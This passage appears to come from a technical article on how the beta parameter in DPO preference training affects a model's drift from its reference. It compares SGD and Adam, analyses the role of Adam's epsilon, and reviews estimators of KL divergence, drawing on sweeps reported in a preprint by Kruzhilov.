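| 0.1 | 46 | 11 | 11 |
| 1 | 9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

With split labels, the runs with beta at 0.1 and 1 reach the exact optimum, and the constraint reading describes them perfectly. The runs at 0.001 and 0.01 stop far short of it, and their margins grow almost in proportion to beta, as the scale reading predicts. Halving beta doubles the distance to the optimum and halves the initial speed, so reaching the same fraction of that distance takes four times as much training.

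When all the labels agree, there is no finite optimum, but the margin still rises and then falls as beta increases. Writing the margin as $u/\beta$, substituting for beta and setting the derivative to zero gives $(u-2)(1-e^u)=0$. The margin is therefore largest at $u=2$, where the implied preference probability is 88%. At this peak, beta is $2.9/\sqrt{c}$ and the margin is $0.69\sqrt{c}$. Four times as much training would halve the beta at the peak and double the largest margin.

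The margin is about $c\beta/2$ when beta is well below the peak and about $\log(c\beta^2)/\beta$ when beta is well above it. The second expression falls slightly more slowly than $1/\beta$. Above the peak, a smaller beta gives a larger margin, even though the run never reaches a minimum.

### Stopping at a tolerance

Kruzhilov's explanation of the same rise and fall uses a different stopping rule. In this model, a pair stops moving once the size of its gradient with respect to $\Delta$ drops below a tolerance $\tau$ (tau). The tolerance stands for several things at once: the noise in SGD, the decay of the learning rate and the end of training. Setting $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)=\tau$ and solving for the margin gives

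$$\Delta=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right)\qquad\text{for }\beta>2\tau$$

If beta is $2\tau$ or less, the gradient is below the tolerance $\tau$ from the first step, so the model predicts no movement. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. Above this range, the margin rises to a peak of $0.278/\tau$ at a beta of about $4.6\tau$, then declines roughly as $\log(\beta/\tau)/\beta$.

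The two models predict the same general shape but differ in the details. The scaled margin at the peak is 1.28 under the tolerance rule and 2 under gradient flow with a fixed budget. At very small betas, the tolerance rule gives a margin of zero, while the flow equation gives a small positive one. Doubling the learning rate divides the peak beta by about 1.4 in the flow equation. In Kruzhilov's model, it halves the peak beta if the noise in the margin's movements stays the same, which is doubtful because larger steps usually bring more noise.

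An appendix to Kruzhilov's paper also derives the flow equation to estimate how much training a run needs to reach the tolerance.

### A sweep on a four-billion-parameter model

The best direct evidence is Kruzhilov's sweep over beta on HelpSteer3, a public dataset of human preferences. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with SGD on about 36,000 pairs for six epochs, in batches of 24, with a peak learning rate of 0.0002 at every beta. Most settings had two to five random seeds, but those at beta 0.2 and 0.3 had one each.

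At the first logged step, the gradient was nearly proportional to beta, as the front factor predicts. The average gradient per parameter was 0.0000041 at a beta of 0.0005, twice that at 0.001 and four times that at 0.002. Over a twentyfold range of beta, the gradient divided by beta was constant to within about 2%. The algebra guarantees this for a model that starts at the reference, so the measurement is mainly a check on the code, and later steps are a better test of the theory.

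To measure drift, Kruzhilov sampled eight responses to each of 256 held-out prompts and averaged the log-probability ratio per token. The values here come from the epoch with the lowest validation loss on the policy's own log-probability gap, computed with beta set to one for every run:

| Beta | Drift per token | Mean margin on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 |
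| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 |
| 0.2 | 0.019 | 15 |
| 0.3 | 0.010 | 12 |

Drift from the reference policy peaked at a beta between 0.0025 and 0.003, where each token in the model's responses was, on geometric average, 2.7 times as likely under the trained policy as under the reference. Below that range, a smaller beta meant less drift, contrary to the constraint reading.

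At betas above the peak, a smaller beta meant more drift in every comparison, as the constraint reading predicts. This range includes the common default of 0.1, which is more than thirty times the beta at the peak. From 0.005 to 0.075, beta multiplied by the drift per token stayed between 0.004 and 0.006, so doubling beta roughly halved the drift.

Even the run at 0.0005, deep in the dead zone, drifted twice as far from the reference as the run at 0.2, so the sweep does not support a general claim that smaller betas keep a model closer to the reference. Interpolating between the measured values suggests that a run at 0.1 would have drifted about as far as the one at 0.0005. Such similar drift from betas that differ by a factor of 200 contradicts Lambert's claim that DPO steps "exactly to the solution set by" beta.

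### How well the two models fit

Kruzhilov located the peak at a beta of 0.00275, midway between two tested settings, which implies a tolerance of about 0.0006. Fitting the curve of mean margins gave almost the same tolerance, 0.00064. That fit also needed a free vertical scale factor of 0.35, because the formula describes the ceiling for one pair, while the data are averages over pairs with enormously varied margins. Kruzhilov describes the agreement as a check on internal consistency, since both estimates come from the same sweep.

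The flow equation can make a prediction without fitting the sweep. Kruzhilov estimated the length of the margin's gradient at the start as about 250, and the learning rates in the run sum to 0.908, so $c$ is about 57,000. Applying each model to the sweep gives these mean margins, where the last two columns are calculations from Kruzhilov's inputs:

| Beta | Measured | Flow equation, no fitting | Tolerance model, fitted |
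|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 16 | 14 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 28 | 28 | 0 |
| 0.0025 | 152 | 68 | 150 |
| 0.01 | 75 | 162 | 94 |
| 0.04 | 29 | 112 | 36 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 28 | 7 |

The flow equation is accurate at the two smallest betas, where the sigmoid has barely begun to saturate. The measured margins there are positive, nearly the same across four seeds and close to what slow, steady training would produce. Kruzhilov attributes this movement to random updates and finite samples, but random movement would lower margins as often as it raised them. The runs appear to have ended while the model was still learning slowly, so "dead zone" is a misleading name for this range of betas.

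The flow equation predicts poorly at larger betas. It puts the peak at about 0.012, four times too high, and overestimates every margin beyond it. One reason is that $g$ does not stay constant. It rose from about 250 to between 360 and 370 during the first epoch, by Kruzhilov's reconstruction. Accounting for this rise doubles $c$ but still leaves the predicted peak at about 0.008. Movement seems to cause further movement here, since doubling beta from 0.001 to 0.002 raised the mean margin more than fourfold, from 28 to 122. The run at 0.002 started more slowly than the run at 0.01 but overtook it in both drift and gradient size after the third epoch.

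Another reason is that 250 is the length of the average gradient over a batch of many pairs. The gradients of different pairs partly cancel, so this value may differ from that of a typical pair. Conflicting labels also keep margins low, as in the 75/25 example. The measured margins come from held-out pairs, which training affects only indirectly.

The tolerance model fits the middle of the sweep much better, but its physical interpretation is doubtful there. Kruzhilov estimates that runs had enough training to reach the tolerance only when beta was above roughly 0.027. The same equation implies that a run at the peak, with a beta of 0.0025, would have needed about eight times the training it got, or about four times if the later value of $g$ applies throughout. Kruzhilov acknowledges that the model strictly applies only to runs that saturate within their budget. Near the peak, tau is probably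 best read as a fitted summary of everything that ended the run, so there is little basis for applying it to a different run length.

A better test would estimate the tolerance without using the sweep. Kruzhilov proposes following the margin during one run, finding the point where its steady growth becomes comparable to its random fluctuations, and measuring the gradient factor at that point. If this estimate predicted the peak in a new sweep, the tolerance model would have much stronger support.

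Kruzhilov also ran SGD with a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, at five times the peak learning rate. The run with a beta of 0.001 reached a much lower validation loss than the run with 0.01, again measured with beta set to one, and so ended with larger margins. The order was reversed on HelpSteer3. Both models predict that a higher learning rate moves the peak to a smaller beta, but the datasets and base models also differ, so the comparison cannot show whether the learning rate caused the reversal.

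### The reference as beta tends to zero

The documentation of Cerebras, which makes AI chips and training software, repeats the older TRL remark that training ignores the reference model as beta tends to zero. (Its source code is based on TRL.) The gradient shows what this means for a training run. When $\beta\Delta$ is small,

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\approx-\frac{\beta}{2}+\frac{\beta^2\Delta}{4}$$

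The reference appears only in the second term, through $\Delta$. As beta falls, that term shrinks faster than the other, so all pairs approach the same weight, regardless of the probabilities the reference assigns to their two responses. At a margin of 10 and a beta of 0.001, the reference's contribution changes the weight by only 0.5%. The gradient's direction therefore loses its dependence on the reference, but its size also shrinks towards zero. A developer who reads the remark as advice and sets a tiny beta to free the model from the reference will get a model that has hardly changed, unless they raise the learning rate to compensate.

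A form of the loss in Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, a blog post, separates the two effects. It gives the policy's log-probability gap, $G(\pi)$, one coefficient, $\beta$, and the reference's gap, $G(\pi_{\text{ref}})$, another, $\gamma$:

$$\log\left(1+e^{\gamma\,G(\pi_{\text{ref}})-\beta\,G(\pi)}\right)$$

Standard DPO requires $\beta$, the weight on the policy's gap, to equal $\gamma$, the weight on the reference's gap, so lowering $\beta$ reduces both. Setting only $\gamma$ to zero removes the reference from the loss and keeps a usable gradient. A separate option in the Cerebras software has the same effect, replacing the supplied reference with one that gives every response equal probability.

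Raising the learning rate in proportion to $1/\beta$ can also keep the steps at full size as beta falls. However, the sigmoid weight makes training ease off on pairs it has already separated, and this effect fades as beta approaches zero. In the limit, training pushes the two responses in every pair apart with constant force, however large their margin already is. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version of DPO without the sigmoid weight, which has the same update, and found that it could make the language model degenerate.

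### Finding which side of the peak a run is on

The front factor in the gradient and its equivalence to a change of learning rate under SGD are mathematical facts. The location of the peak is much less certain, because the evidence for it comes from one preprint, published in August 2026, on models with three to four billion parameters. Kruzhilov trained them with LoRA, which freezes a model's own weights and trains only small matrices added to them. Full fine-tuning or a larger model would have a different $g$ and so, probably, a peak somewhere else.

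The beta at which the effect reverses also depends on the amount of training, so 0.0025 is not a general threshold. In the flow equation, the peak moves up to a beta of 0.1 when $c$ falls to about 840, nearly seventy times less than in the HelpSteer3 runs. A short SGD run with a low learning rate could easily have a $c$ that low, and lowering beta from 0.1 would then make the model move less.

The mean scaled margin, which TRL logs as "rewards/margins", gives a rough indication of whether raising beta will increase or reduce drift. In the HelpSteer3 sweep, the margin on held-out pairs was about 0.03 at a beta of 0.001, about 0.4 at the beta where drift peaked, and 0.75 at a beta of 0.01. If the margin ends well under 0.1, most pairs have barely begun to saturate, and raising beta will probably increase drift. If it ends near 1 or above, raising beta will probably reduce drift. For values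 in between, the safest check is to repeat the run at twice the beta, with the same learning rate and number of steps, and compare the drift on sampled responses.

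## What the Adam optimiser cancels and what it leaves

Under SGD, beta multiplies the length of every step, so very small betas produced little drift in Kruzhilov's sweep. Most developers train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each gradient by its recent size. This removes nearly all of beta's direct effect on step length, but beta still determines which pairs saturate and when.

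### How a constant factor cancels

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed giving each parameter its own step size, based on two running averages. If $g_t$ is the gradient for one parameter at step $t$, the averages are

$$m_t=\rho_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\rho_1)\,g_t,\qquad v_t=\rho_2 v_{t-1}+(1-\rho_2)\,g_t^2$$

and the parameter changes by

$$-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero. The usual settings are $\rho_1=0.9$, $\rho_2=0.999$ and $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, so $m$ reflects roughly the last ten gradients and $v$ the last thousand. Epsilon prevents division by zero. (Kingma and Ba call the two decay rates $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, which have nothing to do with DPO's beta.) AdamW also shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, independently of the gradient.

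Now write the DPO gradient as $g=\beta h$, where $h$ is everything except the front factor. The first average is then proportional to beta and the second to $\beta^2$, so its square root is also proportional to beta. Dividing top and bottom by beta gives

$$-\eta\,\frac{\hat m^h_t}{\sqrt{\hat v^h_t}+\epsilon/\beta}$$

where the superscript $h$ marks averages of $h$ instead of $g$. Beta now appears as a factor only beside epsilon. Suppose that $h$ is steady at 0.02 for some parameter. Its gradient is 0.002 at a beta of 0.1 and 0.001 at a beta of 0.05, but Adam divides each by itself and moves the parameter by $\eta$ both times.

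*Unit Scaling* (2023), a paper on training in low-precision arithmetic, states that if Adam's epsilon is zero, multiplying the gradients by a positive constant leaves the training trajectory unchanged. The factor has to be the same throughout the run, so a beta that varies between pairs or batches does not cancel. It also has to multiply the whole gradient. If a developer adds a supervised loss or a KL term like HyPO's, beta scales only the DPO part. Halving beta then doubles the relative weight of the added term at the start of training, and Adam does not cancel that change.

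### When epsilon brings beta back

The cancellation fails once $\epsilon/\beta$ is comparable to the root-mean-square of $h$. Kruzhilov defines the threshold as

$$\beta_{\text{crit}}=\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{\hat v^h}}$$

and the step is then $1/(1+\beta_{\text{crit}}/\beta)$ of its full size. That is half at the threshold and 90% at nine times the threshold. Far below it, the step is proportional to beta, as under SGD.

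Kruzhilov estimated the threshold from the gradient norms in training logs. For Qwen3-4B on the UltraFeedback preference data, the norm divided by beta was about 89 at the start of training, across 33 million trainable parameters. That is a root-mean-square of 0.015 per parameter, which puts the threshold at a beta of 0.00000065. For Mamba-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the same ratio was 3.4 and the threshold was 0.000011. Both thresholds fell during training as $h$ grew, to about 0.00000004 for Qwen and 0.000000002 for Mamba-2.

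These estimates are a serious objection to using the gradient's front factor to explain ordinary DPO runs. Epsilon shortens Mamba-2's first steps by about 0.01% at a beta of 0.1, and by about 0.1% at a beta of 0.01. Kruzhilov agrees that betas from 0.01 to 0.2 lie far above the threshold, and suggests that this is why developers rarely notice the coupling between beta and step size. An effect that small also explains almost nothing about what beta does in those runs. With AdamW at its default epsilon and a beta in the usual range, lowering beta does not effectively lower the learning rate.

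### AdamW runs at very small betas

To see the effect of epsilon, Kruzhilov had to use betas far below the usual range. The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback for six epochs with AdamW, at a peak learning rate of 0.0000005 and with five seeds per setting. In this table, the middle column applies the threshold formula to the gradient at the start of training:

| Beta | Predicted share of the full Adam step at the start | Result |
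|---|---|---|
| 0.00000001 | 1.5% | Drift near zero |
| 0.0000007 | 52% | Drift near zero |
| 0.000001 | 61% | Drift near zero |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | Clear learning |

A second set of runs at twice the learning rate gave the same pattern, as did runs with Mamba-2. The constraint reading predicts more drift at smaller betas, so the results contradict it for this range of betas.

They don't fit the threshold formula very well either. At a beta of 0.000001, the run should have begun with 61% of the full step and ended with about 96%, yet the policy hardly moved. Kruzhilov also mentions low gradient norms and a training loss that stayed near $\log2$, but a tiny beta produces both however far the policy moves. At this beta, even a margin of 1,000 would lower the loss only from 0.6931 to 0.6926. The measured drift is therefore the only evidence that the policy hardly moved.

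Another of Kruzhilov's experiments, which used Adam on HelpSteer3, makes this more puzzling. It used the normalised loss, which is the DPO loss divided by beta and shifted so that it equals zero when the margin is zero. Since $1/\beta$ is a constant factor, Adam should take almost the same steps on this loss as on ordinary DPO, except where epsilon matters. The runs at a beta of 0.002 and at the limit of zero separated the held-out pairs most, and the run at 0.015 separated them least. So a beta near zero does not itself prevent learning under Adam.

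The threshold estimate may be too low. It treats all parameters as having the same gradient size, but in Kruzhilov's logs for Qwen on UltraFeedback, the average absolute gradient was only about a quarter of the root-mean-square. At a beta of 0.000001, a parameter with a gradient of that average size would take about 28% of its full step, not 61%. Near the reference, drift grows with the square of the movement, so these smaller steps could explain much of the shortfall early on, but probably not why it lasted six epochs. Repeating the run with a far smaller epsilon would test this explanation directly. Even if the estimate for Qwen is a hundred times too low, the threshold is still below 0.0001.

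### Which pairs keep driving training

Adam cancels a factor that all pairs share. It cannot cancel the sigmoid weight $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, because that differs from pair to pair. Consider one pair with a margin of 5 and another with a margin of 50:

| Beta | Weight at margin 5 | Weight at margin 50 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 1.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 5.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.007 | 56 |

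At a beta of 0.01, both pairs still influence the batch's gradient. At 0.1, the pair with the larger margin contributes almost nothing, and the gradient's direction comes from pairs that the policy has not yet separated. Beta therefore affects what the model learns later in training, even when it doesn't change the length of the steps.

*ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as filtering in its analysis of SimPO, which compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses. The paper finds that at a gap of 0.5 in favour of the preferred response, the gradient is already close to zero with a beta of 10 but still active with a beta of 5. It concludes that calling beta a scaling factor is incomplete. SimPO filters pairs from its first step because the starting model already favours some responses over others, whereas DPO starts with equal weights.

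Adam also changes what happens after most pairs have saturated. Under SGD, if the weights on the pairs' gradients fall to a hundredth of their initial size, the steps shrink by the same factor. Adam divides by the recent size of the gradient, so its steps can return to nearly full length if the remaining gradients agree in direction. Each step is proportional to $\hat m/\sqrt{\hat v}$, which Kingma and Ba call a signal-to-noise ratio, so disagreement among the remaining pairs slows the policy. If a parameter's gradient varies randomly from batch to batch by ten times its average, Adam's average step is about a tenth of the learning rate.

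This recovery takes time, because $v$ averages squared gradients over about a thousand steps. One pass over UltraFeedback's 61,000 pairs in batches of 128 takes about 480 steps. If the gradient falls to a tenth of its size halfway through such a run and keeps its direction, the last steps are only 15% of full length, not much more than the 10% under SGD. After another 5,000 or so steps at that gradient size, they would recover to about 94%. Adam therefore keeps a saturated policy moving mainly in long runs, whereas it cancels a constant beta from the first step.

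Theoretical results for linear models are consistent with this. According to *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026), when a model can fit every recorded choice, gradient descent approaches the best achievable margin, relative to the size of the weights, at a rate of only $1/\log t$. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam without epsilon needs only polynomial time to approach the best margin under its own measure of weight size. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that the solution Adam approaches can also depend on how the developer batches the data. These results concern the limit of very long training, so they are weak evidence about a language model trained for one or two epochs.

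### Clipping, epsilon and learning-rate decay

Gradient clipping shrinks any gradient whose norm exceeds a set maximum. *FAdam* (2024), which proposes a modified Adam, describes it as standard practice. Qwen's initial gradient norm is 89 before multiplying by beta, so it is 8.9 at a beta of 0.1 and 0.89 at a beta of 0.01. A maximum of 1 would therefore clip the first gradients at a beta of 0.1 but not at 0.01. Under SGD, this limits how much a larger beta can lengthen the steps.

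Under Adam, gradient clipping mostly affects later steps. Without it, large early gradients inflate $v$ and shrink the steps that follow. In the 480-step example, clipping an initial norm of 8.9 to 1 would raise the last steps from 15% of full length to about 95%. Clipping can therefore increase movement late in training when beta is large.

Kruzhilov warns that clipping also raises $\beta_{\text{crit}}$, particularly when beta is very small. The algebra is correct, but the effect is unlikely to matter. In the Qwen run at a beta of 0.000001, the gradient norm never came near 1, so clipping at a norm of 1 would have had no effect. At larger betas, clipping the norm to 1 still leaves a typical gradient about 17,000 times larger than epsilon.

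A larger epsilon makes Adam behave more like SGD. Raising it from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ multiplies every threshold by 1,000, so Mamba-2's threshold would start at about 0.011. A run at a beta of 0.01 would then begin at 48% of the full step, and halving beta would reduce that to 32%. Lowering beta may therefore slow training for developers who raise epsilon for numerical stability.

Reducing epsilon restores the cancellation. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports a similar problem in a different kind of model. Gradients were so small that Adam's steps depended on the scale of the loss, and an epsilon of $6.25\times10^{-10}$ prevented this. *FAdam* caps epsilon at 1% of the gradient's root-mean-square. In ordinary Adam, that cap would make epsilon shrink along with beta, so epsilon would shorten a typical step by only about 1% at any beta.

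Learning-rate decay limits movement whether or not the pairs have saturated. An Adam step usually changes a parameter by no more than the learning rate, so the sum of the learning rates over all steps roughly bounds how far the parameter can move. In Kruzhilov's main AdamW experiment, that sum was about 0.006 at every beta. Faster decay reduces drift, usually most at small betas, where more pairs would otherwise continue to push the policy, and so it narrows the differences between betas.

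### Halving beta with AdamW

A simple calculation shows what remains of beta's effect. Suppose that all pairs share one tendency, such as favouring the shorter answer, and that a share $p$ of the labels supports it. Suppose also that every pair has the same $\nabla_\theta\Delta$ and that Adam's averages keep up with the gradient. With batches of $n$ pairs, Adam's average step, as a fraction of a full one, is

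$$\frac{p-q}{\sqrt{(p-q)^2+p(1-p)/n}},\qquad q=\sigma(\beta\Delta)$$

The numerator is the average gradient and the denominator its root-mean-square, both without the common factor beta. Beta now matters only through $q$, the policy's implied preference probability. The following figures are for 75% agreement, batches of 16 and a run in which full steps throughout would produce a margin of 20:

| Beta | Margin reached | Exact optimum |
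|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 18 | 1,099 |
| 0.01 | 18 | 110 |
| 0.05 | 15 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 11 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

In this model, halving beta never reduces the margin and at most doubles it, so the margin doesn't peak at an intermediate beta as it does in the corresponding calculation for SGD. In long runs, the margin approaches the $1/\beta$ relationship of the exact optimum, while in short runs it is about the same at every small beta. Kruzhilov also expects Adam to restore most of the $1/\beta$ relationship. Real pairs have different gradients, so the calculation indicates the direction of the effect but not its size.

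Halving beta from 0.1 to 0.05 under AdamW should leave the length of the first steps nearly unchanged, even though the gradient norm in the training log halves. Doubling the learning rate to compensate would be a mistake, because it would double the length of those steps. Later in the run, pairs with large margins have more influence than they would at 0.1, and the policy will probably drift further from the reference.

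The average scaled margin at the end of the original run gives a rough idea of how much further margins may grow if beta is halved. If it was around 0.2 or less, few pairs had begun to saturate, and halving beta should change little. If it was around 1, the calculation suggests that margins may grow by about half.

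## Measuring drift and comparing runs with different beta

A developer can't tell from the loss curve whether halving beta made the model move further from the reference model, because the loss for a single pair depends only on $u=\beta\Delta$, the margin $\Delta$ multiplied by beta. A margin of 50 at a beta of 0.01 and a margin of 25 at a beta of 0.02 both give $u=0.5$ and a loss of 0.474, although the first policy has moved twice as far on that pair.

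Comparing losses can even put runs in reverse order, so choosing the beta with the lowest validation loss can select the run that learned least. For Adam runs on HelpSteer3, Kruzhilov computed each run's DPO loss on held-out pairs using that run's own beta. The run at a beta of 0.015 had the lowest loss, although it separated the pairs least. The run at a beta of zero was one of the two that separated them most, but its loss was exactly $\log2$, as it is for any policy at that beta.

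### Paired runs with the same loss curve

Under SGD, the learning rate times beta sets the length of the first step. Kruzhilov used this to build pairs of runs that begin identically and differ only in where the sigmoid saturates. On UltraFeedback, one set of runs had a beta of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, and the other had a beta of 0.02 and a learning rate of 0.0005. These are the averages over four seeds, with drift per token on the policy's own samples:

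| Epoch | Held-out loss, beta 0.01 | Held-out loss, beta 0.02 | Drift, beta 0.01 | Drift, beta 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5727 | 0.5662 | 0.466 | 0.154 |
| 1 | 0.5539 | 0.5520 | 0.484 | 0.154 |
| 3 | 0.5257 | 0.5307 | 0.639 | 0.203 |
| 6 | 0.5210 | 0.5219 | 0.814 | 0.278 |

From the first epoch, the two losses stayed within about 0.005 of each other, but the drift at beta 0.01 was about three to four times the drift at beta 0.02. If every pair within a run had the same margin, the final losses would correspond to margins of 38 at beta 0.01 and 19 at beta 0.02.

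The policy trained with a beta of 0.02 stayed closer to the reference than the one trained with 0.01 and did better on two benchmarks, although the loss curves showed no visible difference. On AlpacaEval 2, with Qwen2.5-14B as the judge, its length-corrected win rate was 62.4%, compared with 48.6% for the other policy. Without the length correction, the gap widened from about 14 points to 20. On IFEval, which uses code to check whether responses follow explicit instructions, the gap was about 2 points.

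Kruzhilov repeated the comparison on other data and models, with one seed each. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The figures come from the sixth epoch, and each cell gives the run with the smaller beta first:

| Data and model | Betas | Held-out loss | Drift per token | Drift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Ministral-3B | 0.01 / 0.03 | 0.6624 / 0.6591 | 0.721 / 0.116 | 6.2 |
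| HelpSteer3, Qwen3-4B | 0.05 / 0.1 | 0.5826 / 0.5847 | 0.0851 / 0.0083 | 10.3 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.005 / 0.015 | 0.6607 / 0.6593 | 4.056 / 1.325 | 3.1 |

The HH-RLHF losses happened to end close together, but they differed by up to 0.03 earlier, and the training losses ended at 0.62 and 0.53. Kruzhilov suggests that the scaled margins grow at different speeds at first and that six epochs were too few for the slower run to catch up. However, the run with the smaller beta should be the slower one, and it had the lower held-out loss in each of the first five epochs. The cause remains unclear, but matching the product of learning rate and beta doesn't guarantee matching losses.

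Kruzhilov attributes matching losses, where they occur, to both runs stopping at about the same scaled margin. The run with the larger beta gets there first and slows down, and the other catches up. Conflicting labels would have the same effect, because they hold the scaled margin near $\text{logit}(p)$ at every beta. If the scaled margin $u$ is the same in both runs, the unscaled margin is inversely proportional to beta. Near the reference, drift grows with the square of the movement, so doubling beta should cut drift to about a quarter and tripling it to about a ninth. The UltraFeedback ratios are fairly close, at about 3 to 4 for a doubling and 6 to 8 for a tripling. The HH-RLHF ratio is much lower than 9, but both of those policies had drifted so far that the square law probably no longer applied.

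These pairs rule out the narrowest version of the scale reading, in which beta only multiplies the step length, because the two runs in each pair would then have been identical. In all four pairs, the run with the smaller beta drifted further, as the constraint reading predicts. Beta still sets a scale here, namely the margin at which a preference pair stops contributing much, but this scale limits drift, and a larger beta limits it more, as the constraint reading describes. The amount of drift is weaker support for the constraint reading, since doubling beta divided drift by 3 on one dataset and by 10 on another.

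### Estimating drift from samples

Drift is an average over the trained policy's own responses, so measuring it requires generating some. *Lecture 10*, on the website of Lambert's RLHF Book, gives short code for this. The trained model generates a response, the trained and reference models each compute the log-probability of every token in it, and the code sums the differences. The average of these sums over many prompts and responses estimates the KL divergence per response.

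Kruzhilov also divides by length to get drift per token, which is easier to compare across tasks but hides the effect of longer answers. Two policies may both drift by 0.2 per token, but if one writes 200 tokens and the other 400, their drift per response is 40 and 80. The penalty in RLHF applies to drift per response. If a report doesn't say which unit it uses, readers can easily misjudge the drift by a factor of several hundred.

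The estimate is noisy because the log-ratio of a single response can be negative. This happens whenever the trained policy generates something that the reference would have been more likely to write. The size of the noise follows from a simple fact: the ratio $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$, averaged over the policy's samples, equals 1. If the log-ratios are roughly bell-shaped, this forces their variance to be twice their mean. With $n$ responses and a true drift of $D$ per response, the standard error is therefore about

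$$\sqrt{\frac{2D}{n}}$$

In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) trained GPT-2 with DPO to write positive film reviews and measured a drift of 6.76 per response. For one response to each of 512 prompts, they found an error of 0.16, as the formula above predicts.

Small drifts are harder to measure. If the true drift is 0.02 per response, an estimate from 100 responses has a standard error of 0.02, so about one estimate in six would be negative. With Kruzhilov's 2,048 responses, the standard error falls to about a fifth of the drift.

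Kruzhilov's drift estimate for the HelpSteer3 run at a beta of 0.1 was negative after one epoch, at −0.0033 per token, which Kruzhilov attributes to sampling noise. That seems too large for sampling noise alone. By the formula above, 2,048 responses of 100 tokens with a true drift of 0.001 per token should give an error of about 0.0001. The cause could be rounding in low-precision arithmetic, or sampling at a temperature other than 1, which draws responses from a slightly different distribution. When the model is close to the reference, the effect of such a mismatch can easily be larger than the drift itself. An error of up to 0.0033 in either direction at the sixth epoch would put the HelpSteer3 drift ratio between about 7 and 17.

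Amini and colleagues propose an estimator that can't go negative. At each position in a sampled response, it computes the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions over the whole vocabulary, instead of using only the sampled token. They prove that the estimate is still correct on average and that its variance is never higher than that of the single-token estimate. On the film reviews, the error fell from 0.16 to 0.11. The models already produce these distributions when they score the text, so the method needs no extra passes.

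Many RLHF libraries use a different fix, often called k3, which Schulman published in 2020. It adds $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi-1$ to each log-ratio. The added term averages zero and makes each sum non-negative, but $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ becomes very large when the policy produces a response that it has learned to avoid and the reference still favours. In Amini and colleagues' test, this estimator averaged 6.28 instead of 6.76, which they attribute to numerical instability, and its error with one response per prompt was 2.54. It is therefore a poor choice for a policy that has drifted far from the reference.

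PyTorch's k3 function measures drift only on text generated by the policy itself. According to its documentation, the result on tokens from any other source is still non-negative but estimates neither the forward nor the reverse KL divergence. Running the function on the preferred responses in a dataset therefore doesn't measure drift, even though the number looks plausible.

Smoothing can also distort KL measurements. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) includes a sweep over beta for online DPO, in which the model being trained generates new responses for comparison as training proceeds. The reported KL divergence was 0.061 at a beta of 0.1 and 0.887 at 0.002, as expected if a higher beta keeps the model closer to the reference. But the plotting code had smoothed these values, and the paper warns that such preprocessing can itself produce negative KL values. The figures are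 good enough to tell two very different runs apart, but not to set a limit on drift.

### "Forward" and "reverse" KL

Researchers don't agree on which direction of the KL divergence to call "forward" and which to call "reverse". Kruzhilov calls $\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the quantity that measures drift, the forward KL. Jian Hu (2025), in *A Brief Analysis of KL Approximation Methods*, calls the usual constraint between policy and reference the reverse KL. Kruzhilov also uses "forward" for the opposite direction, $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, when describing the token-level variant TDPO.

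Statisticians usually call KL divergence "forward" when it averages over the target distribution and "reverse" when it averages over the model being fitted to that target. If the reference counts as the target, drift is the reverse KL, as Hu calls it. But DPO doesn't train the model to reproduce the reference, so the convention doesn't fit very well.

Confusing the two directions of the divergence can change the conclusion of a sweep. For example, if the reference model splits evenly between two responses and one is preferred 75% of the time, the exact optimum for a beta of 0.1 has a drift of 0.69 and a divergence of 4.8 in the other direction. At a beta of 0.05, the drift is still 0.69, but the other divergence is 10.3. Halving beta therefore appears to have no effect if we measure drift, even though the divergence in the other direction has more than doubled. Writing out the formula or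 stating which model generated the samples avoids this confusion.

### Two cheaper checks

Sampling thousands of responses at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute. Calculating the average margin on held-out pairs takes far less, because both models only have to score existing text. TRL users can get this margin by dividing the logged "rewards/margins" by beta.

However, runs with similar margins can drift by quite different amounts. In Kruzhilov's SGD sweep on HelpSteer3, the runs at betas of 0.001 and 0.04 had almost the same mean margin, but the run at 0.001 drifted nearly three times as far. A long tail of large margins can also pull up the mean. At a beta of 0.0025, the mean margin was 152, while the median was 87 and one pair in twenty had a margin above about 700. Logging the median alongside the mean shows whether a few extreme pairs account for most of the change.

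The other check is a pair loss that uses the same beta for every run. Kruzhilov's version sets beta to 1 and leaves out the reference:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

Since the formula no longer contains the training beta, the results can be compared across runs that share a reference model and a validation set. In the HelpSteer3 sweep, this loss was 13.9 at a beta of 0.0005, 9.9 at 0.0025 and 13.8 at 0.3, so it was lowest at the beta where drift peaked.

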